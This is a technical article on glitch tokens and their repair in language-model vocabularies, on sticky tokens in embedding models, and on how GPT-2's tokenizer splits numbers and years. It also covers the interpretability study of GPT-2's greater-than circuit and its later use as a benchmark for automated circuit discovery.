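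Newer models still fail these tests often. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the full vocabularies of ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, on repetition, spelling and length. Between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary failed at least one task. Using much stricter prompts, Land and Bartolo confirmed problems with only about 0.4% of the OLMo tokens they tested.

Many of these failures probably reflect weak spelling and counting. Between 15% and 29% of each model's glitch tokens failed only the length task. Llama-3.1-8B had 22,026 glitch tokens, while the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same vocabulary, had 15,878. A larger model can spell and count better without having seen the tokens more often.

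### Repairs inside the model

GlitchProber can also try to repair a glitch token by adjusting the model's activity while it processes that token. The program first looks for two groups of neurons, the individual units of an MLP layer: those that are active for more than 99% of ordinary tokens, and those that are never active for them. When a glitch token comes up, the program raises the activity of the first group and reduces the activity of the second.

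Across five models, this repaired an average of 50% of the glitch tokens, compared with 37% when Zhang and colleagues used the same fixed adjustments for every model. It also lowered Llama-2-7b-chat's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 45.3% to 41.7%. Retraining the model on 3,000 repetition exercises instead lowered the score to 22.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions.

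Tang and colleagues got poorer results with GlitchProber on their ten newer models, where it repaired only 25% of glitch tokens. Their stricter definition doesn't explain the difference, because the rate was still 23% when they counted repetition alone. In their tests, their own earlier method, GlitchEdit, which changes the embeddings of glitch tokens, repaired 58%, and GlitchCleaner, which adds a small trained component to the model, repaired 71%.

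### Splitting a bad token differently

A repair can also change the input instead of the model. A string usually has several possible splits into tokens, although the tokenizer always produces the same one. If that split contains a glitch token, the model may handle the string better when it is split into familiar tokens.

Li and colleagues give an example from GPT-2's vocabulary. When they asked text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome, the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome", and the model gave a suitable answer. When they deleted a space from the question, the model received the single token "TheNitrome" and wrote about curry dishes. The nonsense strings in Rumbelow and Watkins's copying test suggest the same conclusion.

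The model must also handle splits that its tokenizer would never produce. Tang and colleagues cite *Broken Tokens?* (2025), by Zheng, Liu and colleagues, as evidence that models can often do this without further training. This is plausible because the pieces have their own embeddings, which the model learned from other text. The model also had to combine pieces into words during training, since many words take more than one token.

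The simplest way to force a different split is to delete the merge that creates the glitch token. Tang and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B. It repaired 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens, respectively, but made 10% and 6% of the ordinary tokens fail, so total failures rose. For example, BPE builds "Infrastructure" from "rastructure", a glitch token in Qwen's vocabulary that looks like a leftover fragment. Without the merge that creates "rastructure", the longer word also broke into three tokens, and the model failed on it.

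GlitchPatch avoids this by keeping all the merges. The tokenizer encodes the text as usual, and GlitchPatch then replaces each glitch token in the result with a better sequence that spells exactly the same text. "Infrastructure" stays whole because its ID isn't in the replacement table, while a separate "rastructure" gets a new split.

The developer prepares the table in advance for each model. For every glitch token, the program looks for ways to spell the string with tokens that passed all three tasks. It estimates which splits are most promising from how often their pieces, alone and in adjacent pairs, fail a few extra prompts. It runs up to eight candidates through three tests, one for each task, and drops any that fail. It then scores the rest on 12 further prompts:

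U = N_fix / 12 − 2 · N_reg / m₊ − 0.02 · Δ / 8

N_fix is the number of prompts that failed with the original token and now succeed, N_reg is the number that succeeded and now fail, and m₊ is the number that succeeded originally. Δ is the number of tokens the new split adds, up to eight. Suppose six of the 12 prompts succeeded with the original token. A split that adds two tokens, fixes five prompts and breaks none scores 0.41. If it also breaks one, it scores 0.08. The program takes the split with the highest score, provided the score is above 0.05, and adds it to the table if it passes four final prompts.

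GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85% of the glitch tokens across the ten models, ranging from 81% to 91%. The average share of the vocabulary that failed fell from 14.9% to 2.3%. Ordinary tokens could not get worse, because the program never replaces them. In a more demanding test, accuracy on questions about ordinary words next to a glitch token changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The repair rate depends on how the glitch tokens are split. In Qwen3.8-27B, undoing only the last merge of each glitch token, without affecting other words, repaired about 42% of them, while GlitchPatch repaired 87.5%. Restricting GlitchPatch to pieces from each token's own merge history lowered its rate to 74%.

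Smaller pieces make any string easier to spell and count, even if its token was well trained, so these rates don't mean that 85% of the tokens were under-trained and now work properly. But the repair rate was 82% for tokens that failed the repetition task. In five models, average accuracy on questions, copying and code completion involving glitch tokens rose from 45% to 68%. The text right after a glitch token also became slightly easier for the models to predict.

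Preparing the table took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 processors. The developer has to prepare it again whenever the tokenizer or the model's weights change. GlitchPatch added less than 0.1% to the average response time, and less than 1% when it made a replacement. It can't replace a token whose string has no other suitable split, as with 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B. It also skips any token that fails all 12 scoring prompts. These could include the most severe cases, although very few tokens in Qwen3.8-27B seem to fail all 12.

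Glitch tokens may also weaken a model's safeguards, which gives developers another reason to repair them.

### Dropping leftover fragments from the vocabulary

Developers can avoid some of these tokens when they train a tokenizer. *BPE Gets Picky* (Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) changes BPE so that it can remove leftover fragments and use their places in the vocabulary for other tokens. At each merge, it drops a token if the merge uses up more than a chosen share of that token's remaining occurrences.

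Suppose " practition" occurs 1,000 times in the sample, including 590 times in " practitioners" and 400 times in " practitioner". The merge for the plural uses 59% of the occurrences, which is below the limit of 90%, so the fragment stays in the vocabulary. The merge for the singular then uses 400 of the remaining 410, or 98%, so the fragment is removed. The tokenizer still has to form " practition" to build the longer words, so it keeps the merge and splits the fragment again wherever it doesn't become part of a longer token. Deleting the merge would cause the problem that Tang and colleagues saw with "Infrastructure".

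This method can't remove " SolidGoldMagikarp", which isn't a fragment of a longer token, and it comes too late for GPT-2.

### Sticky tokens in text-embedding models

Similar trouble occurs in text-embedding models, which turn a text into one vector so that search engines and other programs can compare meanings, usually by cosine similarity (1 minus the cosine distance). In *Sticking to the Mean*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied tokens that distort this measure. In the model Sentence-T5 base, adding the Romanian word "lucrarea" to a sentence several times moves the sentence's similarity to almost any other sentence toward 0.8, while repeating "and" has much less effect.

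The value 0.8 is also the average similarity, u, between the model's token embeddings. Chen and colleagues call a token t sticky if, for all pairs of sentences s₁ and s₂,

|Sim(s₁, s₂ with n copies of t) − u| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. This must hold whether the copies come at the start, at the end or at random positions. Their detector uses sentence pairs with a similarity below u, because the effect is clearest there. It ranks the vocabulary on a sample of these pairs and then checks the top 2% on all of them.

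Across 40 models, the detector found 868 sticky tokens. Many are special markers or word fragments, but some are common words such as "human" and "hello", so rarity alone can't explain them. Two of the models build on RoBERTa, which uses GPT-2's BPE vocabulary with a few additions. They have 27 and 15 sticky tokens, including " there" in one and " schematic" in the other. When Chen and colleagues inserted sticky tokens into the texts of NFCorpus, a test of document search, the accuracy of some models fell by more than half.

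## How GPT-2's vocabulary splits numbers and years

GPT-2's tokenizer also handles ordinary numbers irregularly. Some numbers have their own token, while others are split into two or three tokens of varying lengths. This happens because pre-tokenization passes a run of digits of any length to BPE as one chunk, and BPE then merges digits by frequency, as it does letters. Neither step takes place value into account. Texar-PyTorch, a software library with its own copy of the tokenizer, passes every chunk to the same merging function, whether it contains letters or digits.

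### Three neighbouring numbers

The 2024 blog post *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* illustrates the result with three consecutive numbers. The table adds the merges that produce each split.

| Number | First merge | Second merge | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2249 | 2 + 4 | 24 + 9 | 2, 249 |
| 2250 | 5 + 0 | 2 + 2 | 22, 50 |
| 2251 | 2 + 5 | 2 + 25 | 225, 1 |

The merge list shows why 2250 splits in the middle:

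1. The chunk starts as 2, 2, 5, 0. All three adjacent pairs are on the list: "50" has ID 1120, "25" has ID 1495 and "22" has ID 1828.
2. BPE joins "50" first because it has the lowest ID. This leaves 2, 2, 50, so "25" can no longer form.
3. The next candidates are "22" and "250". The merge for "22" comes earlier, which gives 22, 50.
4. No merge joins "22" to "50", so the process stops.

The tokenizer doesn't split 2250 into 225 and 0, even though the vocabulary also contains "225", because it merges the 5 and 0 into "50" first. It does split 2251 into 225 and 1, because BPE learned "25" before "51". The tokenizer therefore merges "25" first, then joins it to the 2 before it. Changing only the last digit of a number can thus change where the tokenizer splits it.

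### Which numbers are single tokens

Pre-tokenization keeps a space together with the digits after it, so " 362" and "362" are different strings to BPE. The number takes one token in a price written as "$362" but two in the middle of a sentence, where it follows a space. Counts of GPT-2's number tokens can seem to contradict each other when some count numbers with a leading space and others count them without one.

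In the next table, the figures for numbers with a leading space come from *bpe blues*, which put a space before every number from 0 to 9999 because numbers usually appear that way in text.

| Numbers | Single tokens without a space | Single tokens with a space |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | all | all |
| 100 to 999 | about 80% | 45% |
| 1000 to 9999 | about 1% | 2.0% |
| Unbroken run from 0 | to at least 520 | to 361 |

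About 819 of the numbers from 0 to 1,000 are single tokens when written without a leading space. Published counts of single-token numbers up to 10,000 range from 907 to 916. "10000" is a single token, but very few larger numbers are.

Three-digit numbers are more likely to have a token without a leading space than with one, while four-digit numbers are more likely to have a token with the space. Punctuation probably explains much of this difference. In "12,431" the comma forms its own chunk, so "431" appears without a space. Three-digit strings also occur inside longer runs of digits. Four-digit years and round quantities mostly follow a space.

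#### The missing three-digit strings

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, mapped which three-digit strings have their own token in p50k_base, a later OpenAI tokenizer with the same tokens for numbers as GPT-2. Nearly all multiples of 10 have one, but they found no other clear structure. In their example, 710 has a token and 711 doesn't.

The map has no gaps until at least 521. The count of 819 implies that about 180 numbers between 521 and 999 are missing, or nearly two in five. Some strings that begin with zero, such as "034" and "089", also have tokens.

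The gaps probably look so arbitrary because many three-digit strings had almost the same frequency, so small differences in the sample decided which of them BPE reached before the vocabulary was full. More than thirty three-digit strings without a leading space are among the last 1,100 or so tokens that BPE created, including "712" (ID 49517), "713" (50055) and "431" (50080). The last of these strings, "794" (50242), would be two tokens if OpenAI had stopped 14 merges earlier.

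The vocabulary also lacks tokens for some numbers with a leading space. The first three missing are " 362", " 381" and " 382". Their neighbours " 363" and " 383" have the IDs 49327 and 49814, so they were among the last tokens added.

How GPT-2 splits a number that has no token of its own depends on the tokenizer's merges. *bpe blues* found that " 485" becomes " 48" and "5", while " 495" becomes " 4" and "95". The sources disagree on " 362": *bpe blues* gives " 3" and "62", but Teplica (2023), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2*, gives " 36" and "2". The correct split depends on whether BPE learned "62" or " 36" first.

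### Four-digit numbers

*bpe blues* counted the tokens in every four-digit number, again with a space in front:

| Tokens | Share | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| one | 2.0% | 180 |
| two | 95.7% | 8,610 |
| three | 2.4% | 220 |

The two-token numbers split after the first, second or third digit, as in the sequence from 2249 to 2251. Multiples of 100 are single tokens up to 2100. " 2200" splits into " 2" and "200", and " 2300" is also split, but " 2400", " 2500" and " 2600" are single tokens. Among multiples of 100 above 2600, only multiples of 1,000 are single tokens.

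The order of merges affects how round numbers split. " 3500" becomes " 35" and "00", but " 4500" becomes " 4" and "500". BPE first joins the zeros in both numbers. The 5 then joins either the digit on its left or the "00" on its right, depending on which merge BPE learned earlier. BPE must therefore have learned " 35" before "500", and "500" before " 45".

The smallest number with three tokens is 4761, which splits into " 4", "76" and "1". *bpe blues* reports that all three-token numbers, up to the largest, 9984, have this form: one digit, two digits, one digit. Every two-digit combination has a token, with or without a leading space, so BPE can still join any two single digits that are next to each other. Four digits can therefore end up as three tokens only if the two-digit token is in the middle.

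### Years

Roughly 180 four-digit numbers are single tokens, and most of them are probably years. Of these numbers, 22 are the multiples of 100 and 1,000 described above, and a few others look like technical figures, such as " 1440" and " 1070". That leaves nearly 160, which is about the number of years from the 1860s to 2020.

Recent years appear first on the merge list because they occurred most often in the tokenizer's sample. The first complete year is " 2016", with ID 1584. The next are 2015, 2014, 2017, 2013, 2012, 2011 and 2018, all within the first 3,000 entries. Years from the 1970s appear much later, and some from the 19th century are near the end of the list, such as " 1897" (ID 49429) and " 1862" (ID 49658).

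The years that have a single token when written without a leading space are mostly between 1930 and 2020. The run stops abruptly at 2020, which fits a vocabulary that OpenAI built before releasing GPT-2 in 2019. Some of the 91 years in that range may not have their own token, because the lower published total leaves only about 88 single tokens for numbers between 1,000 and 10,000.

People write round numbers such as "1700" both for years and for quantities, and they also use a century's first year in general phrases such as "before 1700". All these uses count toward the same merge, so a round year is more likely to become a single token.

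In both 1700 and 1732, BPE first joins the space, the 1 and the 7 into " 17", and the last two digits into "00" or "32". It then merges " 17" with "00", but it has no merge for " 17" and "32". GPT-2 therefore receives 1732 as two vectors, and the first is the same for 1733 and 1741. It receives 1700 as one vector, with no separate part for the century. The model can still learn from its training text that 1700 and 1732 are close in time, but the two years share no token that would indicate it. Researchers who need years split into a century and two digits have to leave single-token years out of their test data.

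### Counting threads as a possible source

Some people have speculated that number tokens are in the vocabulary because of the Reddit forum r/counting. This is plausible because *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traced several username tokens to the forum's most active members.

If OpenAI's sample contained the comments, BPE must have counted the numbers in them. But a counting thread adds many more occurrences of a username than of a given number, because each comment repeats its author's name while the number increases by one. If the 163,477 posts that Willison cites for davidjl123 ended in every three-digit combination equally often, each combination would have gained only about 163 occurrences. The leading digits change more slowly, so the forum could have added many more occurrences of some numbers.

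Ordinary text can explain the overall pattern without the forum. Small numbers, round numbers and recent years are common in ordinary text, and they are the numbers that most often have their own tokens. People counting to a high number would also have written 711 as often as 710. The forum may have made a few numbers frequent enough to get their own tokens, but nobody can check this without the tokenizer's training sample.

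### Place value in a written addition

Written addition works because digits in the same column have the same place value. The rule is the same for every column: add the digits, write down the last digit of the sum, and carry the rest to the left. GPT-2's tokens don't preserve these columns.

Take the sum 3500 + 4500 = 8000, with a space before each number. The table shows which token contains each digit.

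| Number | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3500 | " 35" | " 35" | "00" | "00" |
| 4500 | " 4" | "500" | "500" | "500" |
| 8000 | " 8000" | " 8000" | " 8000" | " 8000" |

In column addition, the two fives in the hundreds column make ten, and the carried 1 makes the thousands column 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. The tokenizer puts one five at the end of " 35" and the other at the start of "500". Adding the first tokens gives 39, which has no meaning in this sum because " 35" stands for 35 hundreds and " 4" for 4 thousands.

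In general, if a number splits into tokens with the values v₁, v₂ and so on, its value is

N = Σᵢ vᵢ · 10^rᵢ

where rᵢ is the number of digits in all the tokens after token i. For the three neighbouring numbers this gives

2249 = 2 · 10³ + 249

2250 = 22 · 10² + 50

2251 = 225 · 10¹ + 1

The first token of a four-digit number can count thousands, hundreds or tens, depending on the split. The model could add two numbers token by token only if their tokens had matching place values. A four-digit number can be a single token, split into two tokens in three ways, or split into three tokens in one way. These five patterns give 25 combinations for two addends, before considering how the answer splits.

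GPT-2 also has to work out each number token's place value from context. Its attention heads carry information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so when the model processes " 35", it has no information about whether "00" follows. It can combine the two tokens only at the position of "00" or later. A token's ID also doesn't encode its spelling, so the model must learn separately that "249" contains a 2, a 4 and a 9.

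### Difficulty and evidence of errors

The place-value argument shows that uneven splits make addition more complicated to describe, but not how many sums GPT-2 gets wrong because of them. *bpe blues* concluded that the splits made arithmetic look harder for GPT models but reported no error rates. Its author also had reason to doubt this conclusion, because the tokenizer's treatment of words had looked just as limiting, yet the models had become very good with words.

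A model may learn the structure of numbers even when their tokens don't show it. Teplica found signs of this in Distil-GPT2, a six-layer model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer. He analysed the embeddings of the single-token numbers from " 0" to " 361". The ten directions in which they varied most all combined slow changes with a pattern that repeated every ten numbers, often with spikes at multiples of 10. The model had therefore learned something about each number's last digit, although the tokenizer gave it only unrelated IDs.

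Distil-GPT2 also used this information. Teplica gave it sequences of 30 consecutive numbers, and it predicted the next number correctly 99.8% of the time. He then switched off individual neurons to find the most important ones. About a third of those responded mainly to the last digit. One, for example, was much more active for numbers ending in 1.

These results are evidence against the idea that a model must memorize every fact about a single-token number separately. But counting is easier than addition, and the test used only single-token numbers, so it did not cover numbers that the tokenizer splits unevenly.

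Singh and Strouse cite earlier studies that worked around number splitting by putting spaces or commas between digits, so that each digit got its own token. They also found that where a number is split affects how accurately models add, but they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokenizer splits long numbers into regular groups of three digits. The errors they measured therefore can't be attributed to GPT-2's irregular splits.

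Comparing GPT-2's accuracy on single-token and split numbers wouldn't isolate the effect of tokenization either, because BPE gives single tokens to frequent numbers, which the model has also seen more often in training. A fairer test would use equally common numbers and compare sums in which the tokens line up by place value with sums in which they don't. Another would train two otherwise identical models on the same text, one with GPT-2's number tokens and one with a token for each digit.

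## The greater-than circuit and its choice of years

Researchers studying how GPT-2 compares numbers can avoid uneven splits by choosing numbers that the tokenizer splits in the same way. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) did this with years. They gave GPT-2 short prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and examined its prediction for the next token. A war can't end before it starts, so the model should prefer endings above 32. They then looked for the circuit that produces this preference.

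### How the tokenizer shaped the task

All the prompts follow one template, which takes one of 120 nouns that can have a duration, such as "siege" or "voyage". The end year always begins with the same two digits as the start year. GPT-2 reads the start year as two tokens, XX for the century and YY for the last two digits, and then has to supply another two-digit token to complete the end year.

The task works only for years that the tokenizer splits after the second digit. Because " 1700" is a single token, "00" would be an unnatural answer after " 17". Hanna and colleagues therefore left out every single-token year, including the multiples of 100 and the 20th century. They also didn't use the first and last remaining years of each century as start years, because a war that began in 1701 would have no usable earlier year and one that began in 1799 would have no usable later year. In a century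 where only the round year is a single token, this leaves 97 start years, from 02 to 98.

The paper describes the resulting pool in two ways. In one passage the centuries run from 11 to 17, while in another there are 768 valid years between 1000 and 1899. Seven centuries with 97 start years each would give only 679, so the larger pool must include years from the 1000s, the 1800s or both. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The difference could affect the results slightly, because many years from the 1860s on are single tokens, which leaves prompts about the 1800s with fewer usable answers.

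### Two measures of the answer

Hanna and colleagues measured the model's preference in two ways. If p(y) is the probability of the two-digit token y, then

probability difference = Σ p(y) for y > YY − Σ p(y) for y ≤ YY

cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

Probability difference and cutoff sharpness both range from −1 to 1. Suppose that after the prompt about 1732, GPT-2 gives a total of 85% to the tokens from 33 to 99, 7% to those from 00 to 32, and 8% to everything else. The probability difference is 85% − 7% = 78%. If "33" has 6% and "31" has 1%, the cutoff sharpness is 6% − 1% = 5%.

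The second measure is necessary because a model could do well on the first without using the start year. A model that always predicted "99" would have a probability difference of 100%. Its cutoff sharpness would be zero for every start year except 98, or about 1% on average.

On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. Since all probabilities add up to one, a difference of 81.7% means that impossible end years received at most about 9% on average. The most likely token was always a valid end year, and so were 98.6% of the top five tokens. The probabilities fell again 15 to 20 years after the start year, perhaps because GPT-2 learned from its training text how long wars, dynasties and pilgrimages usually last.

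Results varied considerably between prompts, with standard deviations of 19.3 percentage points for the probability difference and 7.2 for the cutoff sharpness.

### Path patching with "01" years

Hanna and colleagues found the circuit using path patching, which replaces a component's activity only along a chosen route, such as the direct route from one MLP layer to the logits.

This is possible because GPT-2's layers add their outputs together. Apart from a final normalization, the vector h that determines the logits is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. To measure the direct contribution of MLP 10, the researchers replace just one term in the sum:

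h′ = h − m₁₀(1732) + m₁₀(1701)

Here m₁₀(1732) is MLP 10's output for the original prompt, and m₁₀(1701) is its output for the same prompt with 1701 as the start year. Layer 11 still receives MLP 10's original output, so any change in the prediction must come from the direct route. (GPT-2 small's layers have the numbers 0 to 11, so MLP 11 is the last.)

The replacement prompts always have a start year ending in "01". A component that normally raises the logits of years after YY will now raise those of years after 01. For a war that began in 1732, this includes the impossible end years from 02 to 32. The choice also keeps the two prompts the same length, because 1701 takes two tokens, like 1732, while 1700 takes only one.

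Hanna and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards:

1. They patched the direct route from every head and MLP layer to the logits, one at a time. MLPs 8 to 11 mattered most, along with head 9.1 (head 1 in layer 9).
2. They then looked for components that affect the answer through MLP 11. It depended mainly on the three MLP layers before it.
3. MLP 10 depended mainly on MLPs 8 and 9, and MLP 9 on MLP 8 and head 9.1.
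4. MLP 8 depended on six heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

The circuit therefore contains seven attention heads and four MLP layers. Since many of the heads also affected the logits directly, Hanna and colleagues included those routes as well. (The captions of two figures refer to heads 7.11 and 8.10, which are probably mistakes for 7.10 and 8.11.)

### Carrying the start year and comparing it

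The MLP layers at the end of the prompt can use the start year only if attention heads bring it there. The seven heads do this by attending from the last position to the YY token.

To see what the heads pass on, Hanna and colleagues used the logit lens, multiplying the heads' outputs by the unembedding matrix to show which tokens they would promote if they went straight to the logits. The heads promoted YY more than any other token in the vocabulary. For 1732, they promote "32", which is a wrong answer but gives the later layers the year to compare.

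The MLP layers make the comparison. The logit lens shows that MLPs 9 and 10 promote the years after YY. MLP 11 promotes roughly the first 50 years after YY, which limits how long the event lasts. MLP 8 shows no such pattern and works mostly through the other MLP layers. The next table confirms this by showing how much performance fell when the researchers patched only a layer's direct route to the logits or only its routes through later MLP layers.

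| Layer | Loss from patching the direct route | Loss from patching the indirect routes |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 has no later MLP layer to act through, so all of its contribution is direct.

### Running the circuit on its own

Hanna and colleagues next tested whether these components are enough to produce the behaviour. They gave the original prompt only to the routes in the circuit and the "01" prompt to the rest of the model. The probability difference was still 72.7%. The paper reports this as 89.5% of the original 81.7%, although the division gives 89.0%. Cutoff sharpness rose from 6.0% to 8%.

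In the reverse test, the circuit received the "01" prompt and the rest of the model received the original one. The probability difference fell to −36.6%. A model that spread its probability evenly over all two-digit tokens would average about −2%, so the patch did more than remove information about the start year. One would expect a negative value if the circuit now used 01 as the start year and raised the probability of the years soon after it, most of which are too early for the real start year.

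Patching in "01" can weaken the transfer of the start year as well as change the year itself, because heads such as 7.10 attend only weakly to the YY token when it is "01". Hanna and colleagues found that patching the inputs that control where the heads attend reduced performance by 15%, while patching the information that the heads carry disrupted it entirely.

They also traced the circuit back to the input. At the position of the YY token, MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0 process the start year before the later heads move it to the end of the prompt. With these components included, the circuit had a probability difference of 71.5% and a cutoff sharpness of 10.5%.

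### Year embeddings and neurons

The tests show which layers make the comparison but not how they do it. Hanna and colleagues found one possible basis for the comparison in the vectors that represent the start years, which they reduced to two dimensions with principal component analysis. In the input to MLP 8, the years from 02 to 98 lay in order along a curve. The output of head 7.10 showed the same order, but the output of 7.8, a head outside the circuit, did not.

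Much of this order is already present in GPT-2's embedding matrix, before any layer has processed the tokens. Only the tokens from "02" to "09" form a separate group there. The paper doesn't explain why, but two-digit strings with a leading zero probably occur mostly in dates, times and decimals.

Such an order would be useful for comparing years, but the evidence that GPT-2 relies on it is weak. Removing the dimensions found by the analysis made little difference to the answers. Hanna and colleagues also applied LEACE to the outputs of the heads, which removes all information about the start year that could be recovered by a linear calculation. The probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

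The researchers also examined the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10. Most of them had almost no effect when patched. Each neuron k has fixed output weights wₖ, and its activity aₖ only scales them. For the start year YY, the neuron adds aₖ(YY) · wₖ(y) to the logit of y, before normalization.

A single neuron therefore can't make the comparison for all start years. If it raised "20" for a start year of 15 and lowered it for 35, its activity would have to change sign. Its effect on "40" would then also change sign, although 40 is a valid ending in both cases.

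Two neurons can do it together. Let neuron A have an activity of 1 for both start years, and let neuron B be active only for 35:

| Contribution | Logit of "10" | Logit of "20" | Logit of "40" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Neuron B, when active | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Sum for start year 15 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sum for start year 35 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

GPT-2's neurons combine in a similar way. The fourth most important one always promotes later years, while the tenth lowers the scores of all years when the start year is near the end of the century. The ten most important neurons together roughly perform the comparison, and adding the next hundred or so makes it sharper.

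### Prompts that use the circuit, rightly or wrongly

Hanna and colleagues tried other prompts to see whether the circuit does more than complete one template. The percentages in the table are the share of performance that remained when they patched everything outside the original circuit.

| Prompt | GPT-2's prediction | Role of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| `The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17` | above YY, correct | 98.8% |
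| `The price of that necklace ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17` | above YY, correct | 88.9% |
| `1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17` | above YY, correct | 67.8% |
| `The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17` | above YY, wrong | over 90% |
| `The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7` | above YY, wrong | over 90% |
| `1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16` | spread evenly around YY | other components |
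| `1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17` | often 04 instead of 05 | other components |
| `17YY is smaller than 17` | YY itself, wrong | other components |

For the increasing sequence in the third row, GPT-2 also used MLP 7 and two more heads. Adding them to the circuit raised the share from 67.8% to 90.3%.

The circuit is active for two prompts that call for a number below YY. In one, the number must be lower because a war starts before it ends, and in the other, because years BC count down. GPT-2 still predicted numbers above YY, and impairing the circuit improved these answers. The circuit's activity therefore doesn't depend on a larger number being correct.

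By contrast, the circuit would have given a suitable answer for "17YY is smaller than 17", but GPT-2 repeated YY instead of using the circuit.

After a short list of random numbers from one century, GPT-2 mostly predicted a number larger than the last one, although nothing in the list indicated that it should. This tendency weakened with longer lists, and after 20 numbers about half of the predictions were smaller. Hanna and colleagues found that the same circuit was responsible for this behaviour.

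Single-token years also limited these tests. In the sequence that increases by two, the researchers had to vary the step for some values of YY to keep 1700 out of the list.

### A general rule or a lookup table

The wider use of the circuit doesn't establish that GPT-2 has a general rule for comparing numbers. Hanna and colleagues point out that the MLP layers could work as a lookup table, promoting a memorized list of later years for the start year that the heads supply. The wrong answers would then arise when a prompt triggers the lookup in an unsuitable context. The researchers place the mechanism somewhere between memorization and a general mathematical ability.

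In the NeurIPS proceedings, the abstract of *How Does GPT-2 Compute Greater-than?* describes the mechanism as "complex but general". The current preprint's abstract leaves out "but general", and its wording fits the mixed results better.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* returned to the question with a technique from 2025. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small. The transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers from 589,824 features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can trace which features contribute to a prediction.

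Goodfire chose the features to study from one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and tested them on about 100 start years. Several are relevant to the comparison, but they differ in how much they depend on the start year:

- One feature in layer 8 promotes years after about 12, and especially those after 60, almost regardless of the start year.
- Another is active only for start years from 6 to 14. It promotes endings between 10 and about 30.
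- A third affects the answer only if the start year is 11.
- A fourth promotes small numbers and suppresses large ones, which works against the task.

Some features respond to other properties of numbers. One promotes even endings after odd start years, and another promotes multiples of five.

The very narrow features look like entries in a lookup table, as Goodfire notes. But Goodfire selected them because they were active for 1711, so the sample favours features specific to start years near 11. Goodfire also picked the clearest examples by hand and found that some features behaved differently in ordinary text. The transcoder is an approximation, with a token accuracy of 59%. The study supports the idea that GPT-2 combines many partial rules, but it can't show how many of them are memorized cases.

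### Comparisons outside the task

The tokenizer's splits made the task much simpler than comparing numbers in general. Since both years in a prompt have the same XX, their order depends only on YY. GPT-2 compares one two-digit token with another and answers with one of 100 tokens, so it never has to combine digits from two tokens or produce an answer longer than one token.

Comparing the last two digits isn't enough when the years are in different centuries. A war that began in 1798 could end in 1803, although 03 is less than 98, because any last two digits are valid if the end year is in a later century. The template uses the same century for both years, so the circuit studies don't show whether GPT-2 first compares the centuries and uses the last two digits only if the centuries match.

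One of the paper's additional tests comes close to this. Hanna and colleagues removed the final XX from the prompt, so that GPT-2 had to predict the century or a complete single-token year. The 100 most likely tokens had 95% of the total probability, and 94% of that went to valid continuations. But repeating the start year's century counts as valid, so a model could do well by copying it. The researchers also measured only GPT-2's predictions in this test and did not look for a circuit.

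Single-token years are a greater problem for the circuit as described. In "The war lasted from the year 1939 to the year", the start year is a single token, so there is no separate "39" token for the heads to copy from. The next token could also be a whole year, such as " 1945". GPT-2 may convert these years into a similar representation, or it may use different components. The published experiments exclude such years, so they can't show which it does.

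The tokens of longer and less regular numbers also often don't line up by place value. For example, 2249 splits into 2 and 249, while 2250 splits into 22 and 50, so comparing the last tokens would wrongly rank 2249 as larger. The price prompt in the table doesn't test this because it puts a space after the dollar sign, unlike ordinary prices, so the number begins with the same " 17" token as a year.

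The circuit is well supported as an account of how GPT-2 small completes a particular kind of year range, and it also works on some prompts with prices and sequences. All of these numbers have a shared beginning followed by two digits, so these tests don't show how GPT-2 compares numbers with different beginnings or token lengths.

### The circuit as a benchmark

The task later became a standard test for programs that search for circuits automatically. Researchers usually treat the original circuit as a reference and check whether a program finds the same components. Hanna has shared a greater-than dataset with 10,000 rows on Hugging Face and updated it in December 2024.

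In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) trained a small network on the outputs of GPT-2's attention heads for ten prompts. The network describes each output with a few features. GPT-2 could give a valid answer to only half of the prompts. If a head's strongest features for those prompts rarely appeared for the others, their program treated the head as part of the circuit.

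*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that needs no additional training. It divides a head's output into an average part and a part specific to the current prompt, then calculates how the specific part affects later components. It takes seconds, like O'Neill and Bui's program. ACDC, an earlier program that repeatedly patches connections to test which ones matter, often takes hours.

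These studies score a program by how highly it ranks the heads in the reference circuit. The usual measure, ROC AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen head from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen head outside it. Hsu and colleagues' program averaged a ROC AUC of 97% across the greater-than task and two others.

Both studies also measured the probability difference with only the selected heads receiving the original prompt. All MLP layers remained in place.

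| Heads that received the original prompt | O'Neill and Bui | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| all heads | 77.0% | 81.7% |
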